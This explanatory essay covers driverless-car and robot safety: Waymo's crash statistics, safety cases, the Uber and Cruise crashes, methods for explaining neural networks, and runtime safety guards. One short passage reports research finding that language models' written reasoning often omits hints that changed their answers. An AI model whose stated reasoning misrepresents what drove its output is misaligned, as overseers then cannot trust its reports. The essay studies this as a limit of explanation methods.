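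A less obvious mistake is to compare crashes per mile with crashed vehicles per mile. If two cars drive 100 miles each and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has had one crash in 100. A fleet's record counts its own cars, so comparing it with the figure of one in 200 would make the fleet look twice as dangerous as it is. Waymo counts crashed vehicles both for its own fleet and for the human drivers it is compared with.

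Some differences remain. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. Its cars also sometimes travel with nobody inside to be hurt. This probably explains only a small part of the result, because airbags still fire in empty cars and airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. None of these problems looks large enough to turn an 82 per cent reduction into an increase.

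### Too few miles for a claim about deaths

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. At the 2024 US death rate, which Scanlon and colleagues give as 1.20 per 100 million miles, the requirement would be 250 million, and Waymo has passed it. Reaching that mileage does not by itself prove that its cars kill no more often than people do.

That conclusion would require a record with no deaths, and Waymo reports deaths and serious injuries only as a combined figure. It says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result about deaths alone. At the 2024 rate, average drivers would be expected to cause about 3.3 deaths over the same distance, so one or two deaths more or fewer would greatly change the comparison.

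The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes rural roads and freeways, and because it counts people killed rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. Scanlon and colleagues criticise Kalra and Paddock for the second mismatch. If, for illustration, there were one and a half vehicles in fatal crashes for every death, the right rate would be about 1.6 per 100 million miles, and 183 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough. A lower death rate on slow city streets would raise the required mileage again. The evidence on serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely, but there are not yet enough miles to demonstrate one.

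### New software and new roads

The formula assumes that the chance of a crash stays the same in every mile, but a driverless car's software changes over time. Scanlon and colleagues, whose company has the largest total of driverless miles, acknowledge that a single version may never cover enough miles for rigorous analysis, and that as the all-time total grows, it becomes less relevant to the current version.

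Waymo's total rose by about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or nearly 4 million a week. At that pace, one unchanged version would need more than a year to cover 250 million miles. To avoid restarting the count after every update, Waymo has to argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, and the mileage cannot show this. The total does show that a long series of versions performed well, which is some evidence about the people and process that produced them.

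Scanlon and colleagues suggest analysing only a moving window of recent miles, or giving recent miles more weight. A shorter window describes the current cars better but contains fewer crashes, so its intervals are wider.

Moving to a new city changes the operating domain. Waymo's page gives a 100 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, but the cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Average human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and would have none about 15 per cent of the time, so the figure is weak evidence by itself. Waymo's record also includes little driving in snow, because none of its five cities gets much.

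A good safety record on one kind of road may say little about safety on another, as Waymo's experience on freeways shows. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the company recalled the cars in 2026 after some had driven past ramp-closure signs. Waymo resumed freeway service in the summer. According to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, three cars then entered closed zones in Burlingame, California, on separate occasions. In November the state barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. Waymo's crash comparison would include none of these incidents, because nobody was hurt and it covers only surface streets.

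### A fault hidden by the average

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing the road. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove on too soon.

The recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains the cause. A feature in Waymo's software keeps its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting Waymo car as being in the school bus's way, and moved the car on to clear the road.

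The car passed a school bus because a change in one part of its software altered the effect of another part that had worked acceptably until then. Nobody had written a rule telling it to do so. Waymo's engineers had approved the release without noticing the problem. They found an explanation within weeks, but only after monitoring on the road had shown more of these events.

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. At the 2 million miles a week that NHTSA reported at the time, that is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. Because nobody was hit, these events did not affect the crash rates, and a hundred like them would not have either. After learning of one incident, however, NHTSA inferred from the fleet's high mileage that there had very likely been others.

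Waymo installed new software in all the affected cars by 17 November. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigation agency, describes how one of these cars stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. To check whether this was a school bus with active signals, the car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who could give it information. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers passed the same bus, so average human driving was a low standard at that spot.

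In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date of the fix, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. That does not show that the software error survived, since the January incident had a different cause. But a parent in Austin would reasonably want to know whether the cars stop for school buses, and cannot learn that from an 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes.

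### Combining the evidence in a safety case

Waymo uses a safety case to judge whether a new release is safe enough before deploying it, and does not offer its mileage as proof. It uses the crash record afterwards to check whether the judgement was sound. Each kind of evidence in a safety case makes up for a weakness in another.

Evidence from real-world miles arrives late and includes few rare events, but simulation can produce rare events by the thousand. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Such results depend on how well the simulator reproduces sensors, tyres and other people's reactions, so engineers stage some of the same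 scenarios with real cars on a test track and compare the results. Evidence about process, such as records of who reviewed a change and which tests they repeated, helps to extend confidence in one version to the next.

The main standard for such arguments is UL 4600, first published in 2020. Its principal author, the Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist Philip Koopman, told IEEE Spectrum in 2016 that carmakers should have to convince an independent agency because he was "not so keen to take their word for it". UL 4600 lists topics that a developer must address or give a reason for leaving out. It does not prescribe particular tests, a minimum mileage or an acceptable level of risk.

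### One branch, from claim to evidence

A safety case under UL 4600 consists of claims, arguments that explain why lower claims support higher ones, and evidence for the lowest claims. One claim might be that a car stays stopped for a school bus until the bus retracts its stop arm. The following branch for that claim is an illustration, not Waymo's own.

The argument is that the claim holds if four conditions are met: the network recognises school buses and their signals, the planning software keeps the car stopped regardless of its other goals, a remote assistant cannot set the car moving by mistake, and no new software release undoes any of this.

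The developers offer tests of recognition on recorded encounters with buses in rain, in low sun and from the oncoming lanes. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the network misses fewer than 1 bus in 10,000, they need 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. They test planning by simulating buses with a queue of traffic behind the car or an ambulance approaching, and repeat some of the cases on a track. They might also show that the software ignores a "No" from the remote assistant while the car's cameras detect an extended stop arm. Finally, they show that they repeat all of these tests before every update.

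After checking each piece of evidence, an assessor has the harder task of checking the argument, including whether the four conditions are enough. An assessor who reviewed such a branch before August 2025 might have accepted simulations that included no case in which the car itself seemed to be blocking the bus. The miles driven up to then would also have supported the claim, because the fault appeared only with the new release. A branch without the condition on remote assistance would have missed the January incident, in which the car had stopped correctly.

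UL 4600 therefore requires developers to keep the safety case up to date. They choose measurements, called safety performance indicators, that would show a claim to be false. An obvious one here is the number of times a car moves while a school bus's stop arm is out. If that number rises above the limit, the developers must find out which part of the argument was wrong. This monitoring catches a fault only after the cars have started to make the mistake, but it can do so before anybody is hurt, as Waymo's did.

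### Confirmation bias and unmeasured confidence

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for and find evidence that it is. She thinks engineers should instead spend their effort trying to show that the system is unsafe.

Her best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although the type had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They had relied on a good operating record instead of analysis, and a company with 271 million good miles must be tempted to do the same.

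Defenders of safety cases reply that the fault lies in how people write and check them. Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to search for "defeaters", specific reasons why a step in the argument might be false, and to record how the developers answered each one. How well this works depends on the assessor's independence and imagination, and an assessor who is paid by the developer and has two weeks to read a thousand pages will not find many defeaters.

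The other common complaint is that nobody can put a number on the confidence a safety case deserves. Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent sure of each of the four conditions for the school bus. The probability that all four hold is 81 per cent if the doubts are independent, 95 per cent if they overlap completely, and 80 per cent in the worst case, where they never overlap. The 95 per cent is also hard to justify, since no experiment measures confidence that a list of conditions is complete. In 2017, two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, examined published methods for calculating such confidence and found that each could give implausible results.

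Bloomfield and Rushby answer that approval does not require such a number, only that no serious doubt is left unresolved. Strigini and other researchers start with an uncertain judgement and revise it as mileage accumulates. For example, an assessor might be 90 per cent confident, on the strength of the safety case, that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, and allow a 10 per cent chance that it is three times the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, Bayes' rule raises the 90 per cent to over 99. Those miles alone could not justify such confidence, which rests partly on the safety case. The result depends, though, on the initial judgement and on considering only two possible death rates. This still seems the most sensible way to use mileage, because the assessor must state openly how much of the confidence comes from judgement.

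### What approval requires in late 2026

In the United States, no federal agency approves a driverless car before it goes on the road. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but not how well the car drives. NHTSA collects crash reports, investigates defects and can force a recall. States decide whether the cars may operate. California issues permits and can restrict them. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", though they may still use city streets. The American system therefore relies heavily on finding faults after cars are on the road, which it can do only if companies report them.

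The United Kingdom has chosen to approve driverless vehicles in advance. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government will authorise vehicles against a statement of safety principles, which must aim for them to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A named company will be responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. Most of this system is not yet in operation. In 2025 the government set a target of the second half of 2027 for the full system and planned to permit small passenger services from spring 2026.

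On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulation for fully automated driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as built around a safety case and a safety management system. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must undergo audits of how they manage safety over the system's whole life and show that their simulations are credible. They must also test on tracks and real roads, record safety data in the car and monitor its performance after sale. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

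The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, a car approved in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition, so the vote does not require Waymo to satisfy a new authority in the United States. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expected the rules to take effect in January 2027. WAM gave a date about a month after the vote, but January fits better with the 1958 agreement, which gives countries six months to object.

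The British and UN standards both refer to a competent driver, but Waymo's benchmark uses human crash rates that include people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo also compares its software with a simulated driver who is sober and attentive, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for real drivers like that, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A manufacturer that seeks approval under the new rules will have to compare its software with a competent driver mainly through simulation and argument, even if its cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles.

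## Two driverless-car crashes and what could be explained afterwards

A crash rate measures how often a fleet does harm, but after a single crash, investigators have to work out why it happened and whether a repair will prevent another. Two crashes are documented well enough to show how much investigators can explain when part of a car's software is learned from data. On 18 March 2018, a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, which General Motors controlled, ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet.

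### Tempe, March 2018

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the Tempe crash from data recorded by the car, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's software. The car was travelling at about 44 mph at night, with an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away.

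Uber's software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on the label. For example, it normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

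| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
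| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software could not calculate speed or direction from a single position, so after most changes of label it predicted that the woman would stay where she was. When a label lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would. It never predicted that she would cross. A straight line through the positions it had ignored would very probably have led into the car's lane.

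At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres.

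After that second, the software could no longer prevent the collision within its braking limits. It was designed not to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The limit on how quickly braking could increase mattered as well as the delay. At 5 m/s³, a car takes 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds, ignoring any lag in the brakes, suggests that the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph if the software had started braking at once within its limits. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph.

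The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone and spent about a third of the driving time looking down. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and still stop in time. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize between two commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

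### An unexplained label

Most of the faults in this sequence were rules that engineers had chosen. The software was designed to ignore an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, to wait a second before emergency braking, and not to brake hard if a collision was unavoidable. It was also not designed to predict that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators had encountered people doing so and trained for it. The fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times without these rules combining to cause a death.

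Faults like these are fairly easy to repair once somebody has found them. By December 2018, Uber had changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. The software also braked without the earlier delay, even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. An assessor can read each of these changes and see what it does.

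The labels are harder to explain. NTSB established what they were and when they changed, but not why the software labelled the same woman a vehicle at 4.2 seconds and a bicycle at 2.6. NTSB says the software never labelled her a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not account for jaywalkers. This better explains why the software did not predict that she would cross than why it never labelled her a pedestrian. According to the same report, the software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk for someone it had consistently labelled a pedestrian, so the label must have been available there. Elsewhere, NTSB says only that identifying objects is challenging for any automated driving system. The bicycle, her dark coat or the angle of view may have confused the classifier, but NTSB does not establish whether any of them did. It also doesn't describe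 the classifier's internal workings, and mentions machine learning only in saying that such systems generally rely on it.

Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through a version of its software from September 2018. This version labelled the woman a pedestrian from about 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and started braking with more than 4 seconds left. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that this version included changes other than the repairs described above. Uber's own test is good evidence that the new software would have prevented this crash. It does not show which change corrected the label, or whether the software would also recognise someone pushing a pram or a shopping trolley.

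### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise (2024) published an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Much of the annex's description of the software is redacted, but the sequence of events is clear.

A Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side when a traffic light turned green. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against her signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, carried her forward and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car struck her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan had.

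Cruise's software labelled and tracked the pedestrian correctly until the Nissan hit her. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But when it planned the Cruise car's path, it checked only whether either of them would get in the way, not what might happen if they hit each other. As she tumbled, the software labelled and tracked her only intermittently. It began to brake and steer 0.25 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, because it had detected something in the space ahead. This slowed the car from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

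Exponent concluded that the impact might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit the pedestrian, but its own figures suggest otherwise. It calculated that the car could have stopped in time if the software had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which gave the software about 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her to make that request. People typically need 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, so most drivers would have been too late, but software can react much faster. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also says that the car had several ways to avoid the impact.

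After the impact, the software selected a type of stop based on where the impact had occurred. It was meant to make an emergency stop if the front of the car had struck a person, and a milder stop after a side impact, moving the car to the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic. It inferred the location of the impact from the last positions it had for nearby objects. The pedestrian was lying face down just ahead of the car, and the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and registered a side impact.

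The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on with the pedestrian underneath. It was already in the outermost lane and should have stayed there, but the edge of that lane was wrong in the software's map. The car reached 7.7 mph. One of its side cameras had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but did not label or track them. It finally ordered an immediate stop because the left rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which it registered as a car malfunction. The car stopped 8.8 seconds after hitting her. She survived with severe injuries.

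According to Exponent, the unstable label did not contribute to the dragging. Cruise had designed the collision software to treat any object that was not a vehicle or something similarly large as a person, so it would have responded the same way whether or not it recognised her. The root cause was that the software mistook the collision for a side impact because of a wrong position estimate. Exponent could explain that estimate by what the sensors had in view, without interpreting a neural network. The map error and the choice of response to a side impact were also conventional faults.

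However, the published parts of the annex do not explain why the software failed to label legs that were visible to a camera. Exponent describes the part that predicts other road users' movements as a deep-learning model, but does not explain how the model made its predictions for the pedestrian.

The recall that followed covered 950 units because the collision detection system could wrongly move a car to the side of the road after a crash (NHTSA, 2023). Cruise corrected the fault with a software update. The cause field in Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) contains only the letters "NR", whereas Waymo's report on the school buses explained which change had caused the problem. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* points to the simpler safeguard of keeping the car still after it hits a pedestrian until a remote assistant confirms that it may move. This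 would have prevented the dragging even if every label and position had been wrong.

### Methods for explaining a learned decision

Neither investigation appears to have used any of the methods that researchers have developed to explain a network's output. A small example shows what these methods do. Suppose a detector calculates its score s for "bicycle" from two numbers between 0 and 1, where w is how clearly a wheel is visible and h is how clearly a handlebar is visible:

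s = min(1, w + h)

The detector reports a bicycle if s is at least 0.5. In the image under investigation, w and h are both 1, so s is 1.

A saliency map shows how much the score s would change if each part of the image changed slightly, which is the derivative of s with respect to each input. If either w or h drops from 1 to 0.99, s stays at 1. The map is therefore blank, as if neither the wheel nor the handlebar mattered.

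Feature attribution divides the score among the inputs by comparing the image with a baseline, such as a blank picture. One common method, which uses Shapley values from game theory, adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one raises the score. If the wheel comes first, it raises s from 0 to 1 and the handlebar adds nothing. If the handlebar comes first, it gets all the credit. Each therefore gets 0.5 on average, which is a fair description of this detector. But the values depend on the baseline. If the baseline already contained a wheel, its score would be 1 and neither input would get any credit. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ combinations, too many to evaluate for real images, so the software has to estimate the values from a sample.

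A counterfactual is a changed input that gives a different output. In the example, the detector still reports a bicycle when only the wheel is erased, and stops only when w + h falls below 0.5. This is solid evidence because the investigator can check it by running the edited image through the network. In a large network, though, many edits may change the label, and the smallest may mean nothing to a person. The one-pixel attacks mentioned earlier are counterfactuals of this kind.

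Researchers can also examine the numbers inside the network by training a small separate classifier, called a probe, to tell from the values in one layer whether the image contains a wheel. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in that layer, but the network may not use it to choose the label. To find out, they have to alter those values and check whether the label changes.

### Tests of explanations

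An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the network arrived at its output. People cannot judge this by looking, because a map that highlights the bicycle looks convincing whether or not the network used the bicycle. Good test scores do not establish faithfulness either, as Shakhovska and colleagues showed with their theorem.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a faithful map should change completely. Simple gradient maps did change, but some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same map as before. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in an image without any training. In Tempe, such a map would have outlined the woman and her bicycle without explaining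 the label. A method that passes this test may still be unfaithful in other ways, since the test catches only methods that largely ignore what the network has learned.

Some newer driving models write out their reasoning before they choose a path, for example that the car should slow down because a pedestrian is ahead. Investigators could read this reasoning without special tools, and it would be very useful to them if it reflected how the model chose the path. Song and colleagues (2025) tested this in *More Than Meets the Eye?* by training models to write out their reasoning and then plan a path, and measuring how the plans changed when different pieces of information were removed. Removing the written reasoning hardly affected the quality of the plans, but removing information about the car's own motion and route sharply reduced it. Song and colleagues suspect that the reasoning is a by-product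 of training and does not determine the plan. Their results apply to the models they trained, and other designs may do better.

General-purpose language models show a similar weakness. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Developers can train a driving model so that its stated reasoning matches its actions more often, but a match alone would not show that the reasoning caused the action.

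### Whether approval needs an explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin concluded in 2019 that people should stop trying to explain black-box models in high-stakes decisions and instead use models they can understand. She argued that an explanation that matched a network perfectly would be as complicated as the network, so any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs. She also disputed the common belief that understandable models are less accurate.

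Her argument is strongest when the inputs already mean something, such as a person's age or the distance to an aircraft. For camera images, she and her colleagues have built networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. After a crash like the one in Tempe, such a network could show an investigator which example it had matched to the bicycle's wheel. But a learned network still calculates their similarity, so part of the decision remains unexplained.

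The philosopher Alex John London took nearly the opposite view in the same year, writing about medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it was effective. London argues that careful proof of a system's accuracy can matter more than an explanation. The tests of saliency maps and written reasoning support his point that a plausible explanation may still be wrong. His comparison fits robots less well, because their reliability can be harder to prove. A clinical trial can measure a drug's benefit in a few thousand patients, but testing a people detector for a busy robot arm would take far more error-free detections of approaching people than a factory could collect. Without that proof, reliability cannot replace an explanation.

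Many engineers want explanations because they have to correct faults and show that the corrections work. Billard and colleagues made this argument in their roadmap, and the two crashes mostly support it. Uber's engineers could not have fixed the loss of earlier positions without knowing about it. If Cruise had blamed the dragging on the unstable label and retrained the network, the car might still have registered a side impact the next time.

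However, the engineers could make these repairs without explaining the labels. They could reduce the harm from a wrong label by changing the rules that acted on it, in line with Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to treat the network as an untrusted black box. This has limits, because a car that brakes for every unidentified object would stop for plastic bags and steam. If they retrain the network instead, they have to show that it now recognises pedestrians with bicycles in general, which replaying one crash can't do. Without an explanation, they would need tens of thousands of independent encounters without a miss, as for the school buses.

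It therefore seems reasonable for an assessor to insist on a full explanation of how the car gets from a label to a movement, since engineers wrote most of that part and can explain it. For the label itself, an assessor could accept strong statistical evidence of reliability instead, if a wrong label is unlikely to injure anyone. If a single wrong label could kill somebody, an explanation can't make up for missing evidence of reliability, because current explanation methods are too unreliable.

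### Event recorders and robots that answer questions

Investigators can explain only what somebody recorded. In Tempe, the Volvo's own control units stored between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact, but not the labels Uber's software gave to the objects it detected. The NTSB depended on Uber for those. It compared Uber's record of the car's motion with the Volvo's and found that the two agreed, but it had no second record against which to check what Uber's software had perceived.

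The records also have to reach the people who need them. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise played or tried to play the full video in those briefings, but that a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly in three of them. Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging because they expected officials to see it in the video. California suspended the company's permit for driverless cars three weeks later. Information moved slowly inside Cruise too. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the contractors who assisted the cars remotely seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but the company's crisis team worked it out for itself early the next morning.

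In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder, to store sensor data and decisions. For a robot with a learned component, the box would be most useful if it also stored the network's exact inputs and the version of its weights. Investigators could then rerun the decision, edit the image and look for the cause of a wrong label, provided the weights are frozen and the hardware repeats its arithmetic exactly. With a record of the labels alone, they could draw up a table like the one for Tempe but could not test why the labels changed.

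*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes building explanations into the robot from the start. In this design, all information passes through a central program that makes the main decisions by logical rules. The program stores goals, prepared plans and beliefs about the world, and chooses a plan that fits its beliefs. Neural networks do only narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in camera images. A second program records which belief triggered which plan, and uses this record to answer questions.

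Their example is a wheeled robot that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store. On its way to waypoint B, it detects an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. If the operator asks why, the robot's central program reports that the sensors detected an obstacle on the route to B and that the robot must not collide with obstacles. An inspector can also ask why the robot cannot go to a waypoint that is too close to a waste drum. The program then tests the instruction without moving the robot and reports which rule prevents it. This lets the inspector check safety rules before the robot enters the store. Because the central program follows explicit rules, engineers can also use formal verification to prove properties of its decisions.

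The explanations of the central program's decisions should be faithful, since they come from the same record of beliefs and plans that produced the action. But Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet implemented the design, and it does not explain how a neural network recognises an obstacle. If the network mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the robot will accurately report that it believed an obstacle was in the way. They suggest having the robot show the operator a picture of the supposed obstacle so that a person can check.

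## A learned robot controller watched by a verified safety program

Engineers can restrict what a robot does with a network's output even when they can neither predict nor explain that output. The distance sensor and relay on the factory arm did this crudely, by cutting the power. The general method goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s so that they could install new control software in running machines without trusting it.

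In a Simplex system, an untrusted controller, which today may be a neural network, drives the robot most of the time. A much simpler fallback controller does little more than bring the robot to a safe state, so engineers can analyse it completely. A monitor checks the robot's situation many times a second, and a switching rule determines when the fallback takes over. The monitor, the rule and the fallback together form the runtime guard.

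The switching rule takes the most thought. The guard must switch to the fallback before the robot breaks a limit, because a moving robot cannot stop at once. Engineers therefore work out the situations in which the fallback can still keep the robot within the limit, and make the guard switch before the robot leaves them.

### The distance at which to brake

Suppose a neural network drives a delivery robot through a warehouse at 1.5 m/s. The guard needs 0.2 seconds from measuring a distance to applying the brakes, and the brakes slow the robot by 3 m/s². During the delay, the robot travels 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 m. Braking takes another 1.5² / (2 × 3) = 0.375 m, so the robot needs 0.675 m to stop. This takes 0.7 seconds, in which a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.12 m. The guard must therefore trigger a stop when it measures a distance of about 1.8 m between the robot and the person.

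For a robot speed v, a delay t, a deceleration a and a walking speed w, the distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a) + w(t + v/a)

This formula assumes that the network, which is still in control during the 0.2-second delay, does not speed the robot up. If the motors can accelerate the robot by 2 m/s², it could reach 1.9 m/s before the brakes engage. The required distance would then rise to about 2.3 m, and a guard set to 1.8 m would brake too late. If the guard measures the distance only ten times a second, it also needs a margin of at least 0.3 m because the distance can shrink between measurements.

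If the distance is set correctly and their assumptions are true, engineers can prove that the limit holds whatever the learned controller outputs. The proof works step by step. If the gap is large enough now, even the worst command the network could send leaves enough room to brake after the next measurement, and the same reasoning applies at each later measurement. Because the proof does not depend on the network's weights, the network can be far too large for the proof tools used on ACAS Xu, and its developers can retrain it without repeating the proof.

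The assumptions do appear in it. If someone is running at 3 m/s, the guard would have to act when they are about 2.8 m away, even if the network kept the robot's speed constant. A guard designed for walking people would stop the robot too late.

### A guard for a nuclear inspection robot

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a guard for a robot that inspects a nuclear waste store. The robot is a small four-wheeled vehicle with a lidar scanner. It runs on ROS (Robot Operating System), widely used software that lets separate programs exchange messages.

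The ordinary control software finds the robot's position on a map, plans a path to the next inspection point and sends velocity commands to the wheels. The design allows for neural networks in this role, but the trial used a standard ROS planner without machine learning. Sensor noise or an error in the estimated position could still cause it to produce unsafe movements.

The guard enforces one requirement, that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. A small program reads the scanner's distances and reports "too close" to a second program if the shortest is below 5 cm. The second program is written in Gwendolen, a language for programs that choose their actions from explicit beliefs and plans. When it believes that the robot is too close to something, it follows its only plan, which is to send a stop signal and record that the robot has stopped. A third program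 passes the planner's commands to the wheels unchanged until it receives a stop signal, then replaces them all with zero velocity.

Benjumea and colleagues used a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program, to prove that whenever the Gwendolen program records that the robot is too close, it eventually records that the robot has stopped. For the program that passes commands to the wheels, they proved that its output is zero while a stop request is active and otherwise equals the planner's command. They did this second proof on a copy of the logic written in a language designed for proofs, because the program on the robot is in Python.

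Both results are narrower than the requirement. The property replaces "immediately" with "eventually" because the model checker cannot handle explicit time limits, so a robot that stopped a minute later would satisfy it. The property also covers only what the program has recorded. The program records "stopped" as soon as it has sent the signal, so the proof would hold even if the robot kept moving.

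The trial covered some of what the proofs left out. In a simulated waste store, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. The planner took it too close to walls and other objects so often that the team had to change the planner's settings. The guard still stopped the robot several times after that. In the laboratory, the team moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving, and the robot stopped every time.

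A 5 cm limit can protect barrels but gives people little protection. With the warehouse robot's delay and brakes, 5 cm would be enough only at speeds up to about 0.2 m/s, even if the obstacle stood still. A person walking towards the robot covers 5 cm in about 0.03 seconds. The stop also blocks every command, including one to back away, so a robot that halts beside a barrel may have to wait until somebody moves the barrel.

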